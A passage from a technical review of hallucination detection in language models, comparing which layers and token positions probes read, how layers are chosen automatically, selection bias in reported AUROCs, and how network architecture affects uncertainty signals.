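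One suggestion is to count layers from the end of the network, because the medians for the three models then fall in a narrow range of 7 to 11 layers. But the best layer also varies with the dataset. For representations read after the answer, the median best layer was 15 layers from the end for trivia and only 3 for medical questions. Each of these medians summarises just three values, so counting from neither the start nor the end gives a dependable rule.

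Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found the best layer nearer the middle. They had each model read right and wrong answers from three datasets, rather than generate its own, and trained a logistic regression probe at every layer. Averaged over three models and the three datasets, the AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. Here, the last layer scored about 0.03 below the best, and always using the middle layer recovered most of that difference.

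Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, found instead that the AUROC generally rose with depth in nine models. They tested each model on three datasets, and the best layer was one of the last three in 22 of the 27 cases. The table compares some of their results with those of the other two studies.

| Model | Layers | What the probe predicts | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
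| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Whether a supplied answer is right | 12–14 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | Whether a supplied answer is right | 14–16 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Whether a supplied answer is right | 18 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | Whether the model's own answer is right | 19 (median) | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Whether the model's own answer is right | 25 (median) | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | Whether the model's own answer is right | 53 or 57 (medians) | 0.83 or 0.89 |
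| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | Whether sampled answers disagree | 31–32 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32 | Whether sampled answers disagree | 31 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Whether sampled answers disagree | 19–28 | 0.68–1.00 |

In the table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B have their best layers at opposite ends of the range. The probe's target may explain much of this gap. Yin and colleagues' probe predicts whether the semantic entropy of the model's sampled answers is high. That entropy depends on the model's output distribution, which the last layer determines, so information about it is likely to remain readable through the last layer. Their probe is also a neural network with four linear layers, which can extract information that logistic regression would miss. No listed study changes only the target or only the probe, so the two explanations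 are hard to separate.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, also favour late layers, though not the final ones, which they say are dominated by next-token prediction. They report an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of the depth and 0.898 at 85%. This shows that a layer can be too early, but two depths are not enough to locate the best one.

### Choosing a layer automatically

Wang and colleagues looked for a property of the hidden representations that would identify a good layer. They had language models answer questions from five datasets in at most 30 tokens, and trained a small neural network as a probe on the last token's vector at every layer. They used 9,000 answers per dataset for training, 1,000 for validation and between 7,405 and 10,000 for testing. They then selected layers using seven criteria and compared the test AUROCs of those layers.

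Two of the criteria describe the shape of the representations. RankMe estimates how many directions the vectors of a layer spread over. It takes the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix that holds one vector per answer, divides each by their sum to get $p_k$, and computes

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr).$$

Two equal singular values give a score of 2, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. The criterion selects the layer with the highest score, on the theory that vectors spread over more directions are easier to separate with a linear boundary. The curvature criterion treats the vectors of successive tokens as points along a path, averages the angle by which the path turns at each token, and selects the layer with the smallest average.

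Three other criteria require a trained probe. Validation loss selects the layer whose probe has the lowest cross-entropy loss on the validation answers. The relative gradient norm divides the size of the loss gradient by the size of the probe's weights and selects the layer with the largest ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio selects the layer with the most consistent gradients. Both gradient criteria come from research on which layers to fine-tune.

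The remaining two use intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. A layer may have 4,096 activations, but if all its vectors lie along one curve, its intrinsic dimension is one.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

The estimator that Wang and colleagues use needs only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. Assume that the vectors around a point are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour falls within radius $r_2/m$ is $m^{-d}$. The ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ therefore satisfies

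$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.$$

The median ratio $\mu$ is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten, because most of a ten-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface and the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. Taking logarithms gives $-\log P(\mu>m)=d\log m$, a straight line in $\log m$ through the origin with slope $d$. The estimator computes $\mu$ for every vector, finds the share of ratios above each value, and fits this line to estimate $d$.

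The simplest rule would be to take the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. However, Wang and colleagues noticed that the dimension often peaks twice, once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. They attribute the later peak to details of wording and the earlier one to abstract meaning. Their own rule, First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), therefore takes the first peak that passes a test:

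1. Find every layer whose intrinsic dimension is higher than that of the layers next to it.
2. Starting with the earliest of these peaks, look ahead $w$ layers. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step from the next layer to the end of this window and ends up higher than the peak.
3. Select the earliest remaining peak. If none remains, select the earliest one found in step 1.

Suppose eleven layers have dimensions 8, 11, 10, 12, 15, 17, 16, 14, 18, 20 and 19, and $w$ is 3. The first peak is layer 2, with dimension 11. The next three values, 10, 12 and 15, rise steadily to more than 11, so the rule discards layer 2 as a small bump on the way up. The next peak is layer 6, with dimension 17. The next three values, 16, 14 and 18, end higher than 17 but fall before they rise, so the rule keeps layer 6. Taking the highest dimension would have selected layer 10.

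### How the criteria compare

The table gives the average AUROC of the probe at the selected layer. The first three columns are averages over the five question-answering datasets, and the last two are averages over two summarisation datasets, where the probe predicts whether a summary is faithful to its source. Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) are instruction-tuned models, and Llama-1B is a smaller base model.

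| Criterion | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama-1B, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.610 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.634 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.636 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
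| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.648 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.706 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

Choosing the layer by a bad criterion makes the uncertainty estimates much worse. Selecting by signal-to-noise ratio gives 0.603 on Llama's answers, compared with 0.725 for the best criteria. Taking the first effective peak also works clearly better than taking the highest intrinsic dimension, which often selects a very late layer.

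The advantage over validation loss is much less clear. On Llama's answers the two have nearly the same average, 0.7253 for FEPoID and 0.7250 for validation loss, although validation loss is 0.035 better on TriviaQA and FEPoID is 0.021 better on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. FEPoID is slightly better for Mistral and slightly worse for Llama-1B. Reading the last token of the answer's first sentence, instead of the last token of the whole answer, raises both Llama averages to about 0.875, a far larger gain than any difference between the two criteria.

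FEPoID does better on summaries, where it beats validation loss by 0.017 on Llama and 0.060 on Mistral. Part of the gap may come from using loss to predict AUROC. For example, a probe that gives every right answer a probability of 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.49 has a perfect AUROC, but its loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a probe that always outputs 0.5. Selecting the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation answers would be more direct, but Wang and colleagues do not include that criterion.

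Evidence that the first peak marks abstract meaning is weak. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes at the selected layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on either side. Probes at all seven layers predicted the topic of news articles with AUROCs between 0.983 and 0.984. The probe at the selected layer was the best at detecting sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb, but only by 0.003. These tests show that the selected layer represents meaning well, but that its neighbours do so almost as well.

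### The cost of checking every layer

Wang and colleagues' timings suggest that evaluating every layer is practical for the probes they use, although they justify their rule by arguing that doing so takes too much computation. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training a probe at all 32 layers and computing the validation losses took 30 seconds on average. Estimating the intrinsic dimension at all 32 layers took 10 seconds, so their rule saves about 20 seconds per dataset. Lee, Seo and Lim similarly report that scoring every layer by cross-validation took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples on one GPU.

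Both approaches also need the hidden representations from every layer. For 10,000 answers and 32 layers, with 4,096 two-byte activations per layer, these take up about 2.6 gigabytes. The new rule chooses a layer without labels, but training the final probe still requires labelled answers. The rule could be more useful for density and distance scores, which can work without those labels, but Wang and colleagues tested it only with trained probes.

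Checking every layer takes a long time when training the estimator requires running the language model repeatedly. Mrykhin and Malykh's method, for example, adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input and optimizes them together with the probe, so every training step runs the model. Training one such probe on mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B took about 27 hours. At that rate, trying all 64 layers one after another would take about ten weeks. A layer-selection criterion that is quick to compute would help, although an ordinary linear probe could also narrow down the candidates.

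### Selection bias

Checking every layer and picking the best also introduces selection bias. The layer with the highest AUROC on a set of answers probably ranks first partly by chance, so its score on those answers overstates how well it will do on new ones. The size of this bias depends on how precisely each layer's AUROC is estimated.

A common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative cases, is

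$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}},$$

where $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. With 100 right answers, 100 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.037. Suppose that 32 layers all have this true AUROC and that their errors are independent. The highest of 32 independent normal values lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would appear to have an AUROC of almost 0.78. The apparent gain of nearly 0.08 would be pure luck.

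Real layers have correlated errors, because each layer builds on the one before and researchers test all of them on the same answers. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, the expected bias would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, bringing it down to about 0.024. More data also reduces the bias. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, it would be about 0.024 even with independent errors, and under 0.01 with a correlation of 0.9. But researchers seldom vary only the layer. Trying ten token positions at each of the 32 layers gives 320 options, and if their errors were independent, the expected bias would be about 0.11 on the smaller dataset.

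A held-out split removes this bias from the reported result. The researcher trains the probes on one part of the data, selects the layer on a second, and measures that layer's AUROC on a third. The selected layer may have scored well on the second part by chance, but this does not inflate its score on the third. If there are too few answers to split three ways, the researcher can instead use nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of splits selects the layer and an outer round measures it. When Lee, Seo and Lim applied a stricter version of this procedure, their estimates changed by at most 0.010.

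Yin and colleagues divided their data into training, validation and test sets but selected each layer by its performance on the test set, so their AUROCs are probably somewhat too high. Chance could also have shifted some of their best layers by a few positions, but it is very unlikely to have put 22 of the 27 next to the output. Any AUROC for an oracle layer has the same upward bias, because an oracle layer is by definition the one that did best on the test data.

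A held-out split gives an unbiased score for the selected layer, but it doesn't guarantee that this layer is the best. With 200 validation answers, the choice among several layers that perform about equally well is mostly random, but this does little harm. The validation data mainly needs to rule out layers that are much worse.

### Concatenating layers

Giving the probe several layers at once avoids having to choose one. Concatenation joins their vectors end to end, so three layers of 4,096 activations each become one vector of 12,288. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that using four layers between 60% and 85% of the depth raised the AUROC by 0.017 over any one of them.

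They also compared probes on concatenated upper layers with single-layer probes in 12 models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, concatenation averaged 0.718 and the single layer 0.706. On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, the averages were 0.883 and 0.879. Results for individual models varied much more. On TruthfulQA, concatenation was 0.111 better for Qwen3-32B and 0.062 worse for Qwen2.5-72B. These differences may not be due to the number of layers, because the concatenated vectors were averaged over all answer tokens, while the single-layer probe used only the last token. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, neither probe beat guessing with Llama-3.3-70B.

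Concatenating layers can make a probe much worse. Lee, Seo and Lim concatenated the layers at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth and got an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer alone. The concatenated vector contains everything in the middle layer's vector, so the loss must come from fitting the probe, not from missing information. With three times as many weights to estimate from the same examples, a probe can more easily pick up chance patterns in the training data.

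### Averaging over a band of layers

Lee, Seo and Lim's own method, LayerMix, combines the probes' outputs instead of their inputs. It measures the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at every layer by cross-validation within the training data. It then selects the five layers with the highest AUROC, trains a separate probe at each on all the training data, and averages the five probabilities. The selected layers are usually adjacent. In Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, for example, they were layers 17 to 21.

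LayerMix averaged 0.954 across the three models and three datasets, compared with 0.952 for the oracle layer. In a wider test on 25 models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, it equalled or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement over a good single layer is tiny, as expected if neighbouring layers make similar errors. If the errors of five probes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, averaging the probes reduces the variance by only 8%. In practice, LayerMix matches the oracle layer without needing test data to find it, though this improves on the middle layer by only 0.013.

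Including more layers doesn't help. Averaging ten layers gave an AUROC of 0.952 and averaging all of them gave 0.944, only slightly better than the middle layer alone. On TruthfulQA, averaging all layers gave 0.916, worse than the middle layer's 0.924. Benkert and colleagues saw a larger drop in image classifiers when they weighted every layer equally. How LayerMix selects its layers also matters. Lee, Seo and Lim tried picking the five layers where the averages of right and wrong answers were furthest apart relative to their spread. These layers were scattered through the network, and the AUROC fell to 0.943.

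All these LayerMix results use answers supplied by the datasets. In a small pilot, Lee, Seo and Lim took a direction that separated supplied right and wrong answers and used it to score answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, about the same as guessing. Averaging over a band of layers may still work for a model's own answers, but it would need new probes, and the best band may cover different layers.

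### Attention across layers

LayerMix uses the same layers for every answer. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues developed CLAP, a probe that can weight layers differently for each answer. It takes the vector of the answer's last token from every layer and compresses each one to 128 numbers. It then treats these short vectors as a sequence, like the tokens of a sentence, and adds a trainable vector at the start. One or two transformer layers combine information from the other vectors into this extra one, using attention weights that depend on the answer. A linear classifier then uses the resulting vector to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

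Across five language models, CLAP's average AUROC was only 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer, which is a weak baseline if a middle layer works better. Plain concatenation did slightly better than CLAP when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. With Llama-7B and each layer compressed to 128 numbers for both methods, concatenation scored 0.827 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.820 for CLAP, and 0.870 on Natural Questions (a set of Google search queries), compared with 0.866.

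Lee, Seo and Lim trained CLAP on their supplied answers, using its official code, and got an average AUROC of 0.928. That is higher than their last-layer probe scored but lower than logistic regression on the middle layer. CLAP was at a slight disadvantage because it trained on two thirds of the data in each round, while the other probes trained on four fifths.

The case for CLAP is stronger when the test questions come from a different dataset than the training questions. Suresh and colleagues tested it on twenty pairs of training and test datasets and compared it with the single layer that did best on validation data from the training dataset. In relative terms, CLAP's AUROC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher in four of the language models but 1.6% lower in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the underlying scores are very low. With Llama-7B, CLAP trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.574 on questions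 about which country a city is in, while concatenating all layers without compression gave 0.575.

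## Which token is read, and how the answer is written

Each layer has one vector per token, so an estimator needs to use one of these vectors or a summary of them. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token of the prompt, at or just before the last token of the answer, or at the tokens that state the answer, or they average the vectors over the whole response. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of questions that mix Hindi and English, tests both the last prompt token and the last answer token because earlier studies differ on which is more informative.

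### What each position can contain

A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the last prompt token is the same whatever answer follows. This vector can reflect how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, but if the model samples several answers to one question, a score computed from it will be the same for all of them.

This limits the AUROC. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that identified the two halves perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90. With chances of 70% and 30%, the limit would be 0.70, and if the model had the same chance of being correct on every question, it would be 0.50. The limit doesn't apply if the model always picks the most probable token, because the prompt then determines the answer. Even so, much of the computation that produces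 the answer happens at later tokens.

The vector at the last answer token can contain information from the question and the whole answer, but in practice it may mostly reflect the latest words, which aren't always about the question. The vectors at the tokens that state the answer can contain information from the question but not from any later correction. If a model writes "Sydney" and then changes its answer to "Canberra", the vector at "Sydney" contains nothing about the change.

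Averaging includes every token but can dilute information that only a few of them carry. Suppose a wrong answer shifts one activation by $\delta$ at a single token, and the activation also varies independently from token to token with standard deviation $s$. At that token, the shift is $\delta/s$ standard deviations. Averaging over $T$ tokens divides the shift by $T$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{T}$, which leaves

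$$\frac{\delta/T}{s/\sqrt{T}}=\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{T}}.$$

Averaging over a 50-token answer makes the shift about seven times smaller relative to the noise if only one token carries it, and about seven times larger if all 50 do. Both effects are probably weaker in practice because noise in real activations is correlated across tokens, but averaging can still help or hurt depending on how the information is spread.

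### The tokens that state the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about correctness is concentrated in what they call the exact answer tokens. These are the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford".

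They let four language models answer questions from ten datasets with no length limit, then trained logistic regression probes at several token positions, choosing the layer separately for each position. The table gives the AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Winobias, the model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, and Math contains arithmetic word problems.

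| Token read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-last of the answer | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

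The exact answer token is best in every column, though its lead over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. For Mistral on trivia, the last prompt token gives a higher AUROC than the end of the answer, even before the model has written anything. When Orgad and colleagues probed every token, the AUROC was high right after the prompt, fell as the answer began, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again, but less, towards the end.

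For some of the other datasets and models, reading a different token gave a higher AUROC than reading the exact answer. With the base version of Mistral, when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC was 0.88 at the last prompt token and 0.84 at the exact answer. With the base version of Llama, on questions about film roles, it was 0.82 at the last token and 0.80 at the exact answer.

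Finding the exact answer tokens is difficult in practice. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the response for the reference answer. If that failed, they asked an instruction-tuned Mistral up to five times to extract the answer. Wang and colleagues object that nobody has the reference answer in real use, and that a second model adds computation.

The reference answer isn't strictly necessary, however. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models extracted the exact answer from its own output 95% to 99% of the time. Extraction still requires an extra model call for each response, and the trial doesn't show that the probe's AUROC stays as high without the reference answer.

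The search method could also have affected the results. It locates many right answers by matching the reference and wrong ones by asking a model, and the two procedures may pick slightly different tokens. In "Hartford, Connecticut", for example, one might pick "Hartford" and the other "Connecticut". A probe might learn to use that difference. Orgad and colleagues also excluded refusals and questions for which they found no valid exact answer, but a detector in use has to handle such responses.

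### Stopping after the first sentence

Wang and colleagues propose reading the last token of the first sentence as a simpler approximation. A small program scans the response from left to right and stops at the first full stop that ends a sentence. It skips ellipses, decimal numbers such as 3.14, abbreviations such as "U.S." and "Dr.", and initials in names. This first-sentence truncation needs neither a reference answer nor a second model.

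Some models go on writing after they have answered, and the last token's vector may then have little to do with the answer. Wang and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it reached the 30-token limit in mid-sentence. When asked for a novelist's date of birth, it gave a date and then started describing the novelist's books. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stopped after one sentence.

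The table gives the average AUROC over their five question-answering datasets, at the layers their selection rule chose.

| Model | Last token of the response | Last token of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.790 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 0.754 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 0.706 | 0.786 |

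The AUROC for the instruction-tuned Mistral is 0.128 higher than for the instruction-tuned Llama at the last token, but the two are almost equal at the end of the first sentence. Most of the difference at the last token therefore came from when the models stopped writing, rather than from how much information about errors their hidden representations contain.

Output-side scores also benefit. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.531 to 0.749 for Llama, but only from 0.656 to 0.658 for Mistral.

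Truncation can change which answer the probe is judging. When asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then noted that both were American and concluded "yes". The first sentence is wrong and the conclusion is right, so the correctness label has to refer to the same stretch of text as the probe. Truncating after the first sentence also doesn't suit models that reason before answering, because their first sentence normally ends before they have stated any answer.

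### Averages, maxima and learned selection

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging over tokens did worse than using the last token, because the vectors of early tokens cannot reflect what comes later. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports the opposite, using the hidden representations of an observer model that reads another model's response. Averaging over the response beat reading a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and observer. At the selected layers, averaging had an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.803, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-last token.

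The last prompt token gave only 0.522 to 0.524, far below the 0.72 to 0.82 in the first table. One likely reason is that Orgad and colleagues took the vector from the model that was about to answer, and that vector can reflect the model's own chance of success. An observer's vector at that token contains no information about a response that another model wrote. The datasets also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

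Srey and colleagues found little difference between the mean representation and the last token when answers were very short, with AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.819 respectively, averaged over their datasets and models. The comparison varies layer as well as token position, because their mean also averages over all layers, while the last-token score uses only the last layer.

Taking the maximum of each activation across tokens preserves a single strong response however long the text is, whereas averaging can dilute it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this rationale for using the maximum within a reasoning step. However, the maximum also preserves a single irrelevant extreme value.

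The choice of tokens can also be part of training. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) introduced HaMI, which learns which tokens to use from labels that apply only to whole answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) points out that HaMI scores each token separately, so it cannot combine different features from different tokens. The proposed alternative first converts each token's vector $h_i$ into a set of learned features and then takes the maximum of each feature over the tokens:

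$$u_i=\max(0,W^{\top}h_i),\qquad v_j=\max_i\,(u_i)_j.$$

A linear layer turns $v$ into the final score. If one feature responds to a name and another to a contradiction ten tokens later, $v$ contains both responses.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

The prompt affects what a model writes and where the answer appears. Srey and colleagues compared three instructions on multiple-choice science and common-sense questions. One asked for only the final answer, one for a single sentence of reasoning before the answer, and one for step-by-step reasoning. They trained probes on responses from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B-Instruct.

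Probes generally did worst with the single sentence of reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, they recovered part of the loss and occasionally did as well as or better than with direct answers. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, so worse answers alone don't explain the probes' decline. Srey and colleagues suggest that one-sentence explanations add formulaic text with little information about correctness, while longer reasoning contains more relevant material.

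They also tested whether averaging over the extra text dilutes the information. For Gemma's answers to yes-or-no questions, they kept the full response but averaged only over the answer tokens. Some scores based on hidden representations improved, while several based on output probabilities became much worse. Dilution therefore explains at most part of the effect. Each answer token's vector also depends on the reasoning before it, so leaving the reasoning out of the average does not remove its influence.

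Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers by default, but the best choice depends on the task. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' ability to detect its errors. Srey and colleagues ran each experiment once, with about 200 to 250 test answers for each multiple-choice dataset, so small differences between the prompts could be due to chance.

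### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before answering, so a probe on the last prompt token reads the hidden state long before the answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested such probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. At high effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the majority of five sampled answers would be right. A small neural network reached 0.76, so the hidden state still held some information that a linear probe could not use.

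*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe's performance at different positions in Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning on mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.787 at the first step, 0.754 at the last step and 0.800 at the last token of the trace. Averaging the probe's scores over all steps gave 0.827. The paper concludes that the first step is almost as informative as the full trace, but the test had only 89 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the first step runs from 0.634 to 0.840. In a version of Qwen 7B trained to reason like the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC rose from 0.686 at the first step to 0.852 for the full trace.

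A high AUROC at the first step may largely reflect how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined this in a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden representations. Difficulty does not explain everything, though, because in pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

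Kirin's earlier tests read all the text before the line that gives the final answer. A later audit found that 56% of the responses to one set of logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe at that point may therefore be checking an answer already in the text rather than predicting one.

Waiting until the end of a long trace doesn't guarantee good detection either. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that reads one token position per reasoning step in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked.

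They also sampled continuations from many points in each trace to see whether a correct answer was still possible. In some wrong traces, it was possible until one step ruled it out. At the final step, the probe gave 81% of these traces from the larger model at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that had stayed recoverable throughout. In about half of all traces, the position the probe used for the final step was in an earlier step, so it did not cover the end of the trace. No single probe they tested located the step that ruled out a correct answer better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace.

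### Comparing results from different tokens

For Mistral's arithmetic answers, changing which token the probe read raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.92. Lee, Seo and Lim's probes differed by only about 0.03 between the best layer and the last. If a new probe reads the exact answer and an older one reads the last token, the new probe may therefore do better purely because of the token's position. A fair comparison uses the same token and stopping rule for both probes, and selects the layer separately for each position.

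The estimator must also suit the tokens it scores. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes for concepts in text at the last token, then applied them to every token and took the highest score. In every case, this did worse than using the last token alone. None of the probes had been fitted to all the tokens, so the result doesn't show that reading every token is a bad idea.

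Baselines computed from the model's output also need to use only the exact answer tokens if they are to be compared fairly with a probe that reads those tokens. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia, the lowest logit (the raw score that goes into the softmax) of any token in the response detected errors with an AUROC of 0.63. Using only the exact answer tokens raised this to 0.75. The probe at the exact answer scored 0.85, which is 0.22 above the first baseline and 0.10 above the second. For the base version of Mistral, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens reached 0.85, slightly better than the probe's 0.84.

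## How architecture changes the signal

An estimator can only use information that the network's layers pass on, which depends partly on how the layers are built and connected. Researchers have studied this effect of architecture most closely in image classifiers. Comparisons between language models are harder to interpret because models from different developers differ in much more than architecture.

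### Shortcut connections

A residual network, or ResNet, adds the input of each block to its output:

$$x'=x+f(x).$$

In the toy problem, only the coordinate $x_1$ predicts the label. A plain layer that computes $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,0)$ drops the second coordinate. A residual block with the same $f$ outputs $x+f(x)=(2x_1,x_2)$, so it keeps the second coordinate. To remove $x_2$, the block would have to learn to subtract it, which would not improve the classification.

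The shortcut makes feature collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ is never more than $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$. Then

$$\lVert x'-y'\rVert\ge(1-L)\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

If $L$ is 0.1, two inputs keep at least about 35% of their distance after ten blocks. If $L$ is 1 or more, the bound guarantees nothing. For example, a block with $f(x)=-x$ would map all inputs to the same point. Ordinary training does not limit $L$, although spectral normalisation can.

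Two design details also make standard ResNets somewhat less sensitive to differences between inputs. Where a block halves the resolution, its shortcut usually uses only one position in each 2 by 2 patch. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* averages all four positions instead. The usual activation function turns every negative value into 0, so −1 and −5 become identical. The paper replaces it with one that multiplies negative values by 0.01, which keeps them distinct.

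### LeNet, VGG and ResNet

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* compared three networks on telling clothing from clear and ambiguous digits: LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s; VGG-16, a deeper one without shortcut connections; and a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. The density of hidden representations had an AUROC of 0.71 in LeNet, 0.89 in VGG-16 and 0.999 in the ResNet. Softmax entropy scored 0.83 or 0.84 in all three, so the difference lies in the hidden representations. In VGG-16, the later layers seem to lose much of the signal, since Jimenez and Katzfuss got an AUROC of 1.0 on this task using an earlier layer.

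The three networks differ in depth and training as well as in shortcuts. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. It compares VGG-16 with a Wide ResNet (28 layers, each with ten times the usual number of channels), both trained without spectral normalisation. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Trained on | Images to detect | Wide ResNet, entropy | Wide ResNet, density | VGG-16, entropy | VGG-16, density |
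|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.858 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.767 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.743 |

The density works better in the Wide ResNet than in VGG-16 in every row. With CIFAR-10 as training data, however, the Wide ResNet's lead is even larger when softmax entropy is used. VGG-16 is the weaker network there, with an accuracy of 93.6% compared with 96.0%, and it benefits more from using the density instead of the entropy. The best evidence that shortcut connections help is the fourth row, where the density beats the entropy by 0.10 in the Wide ResNet and loses to it in VGG-16. But in the last row the density loses to the entropy in both networks.

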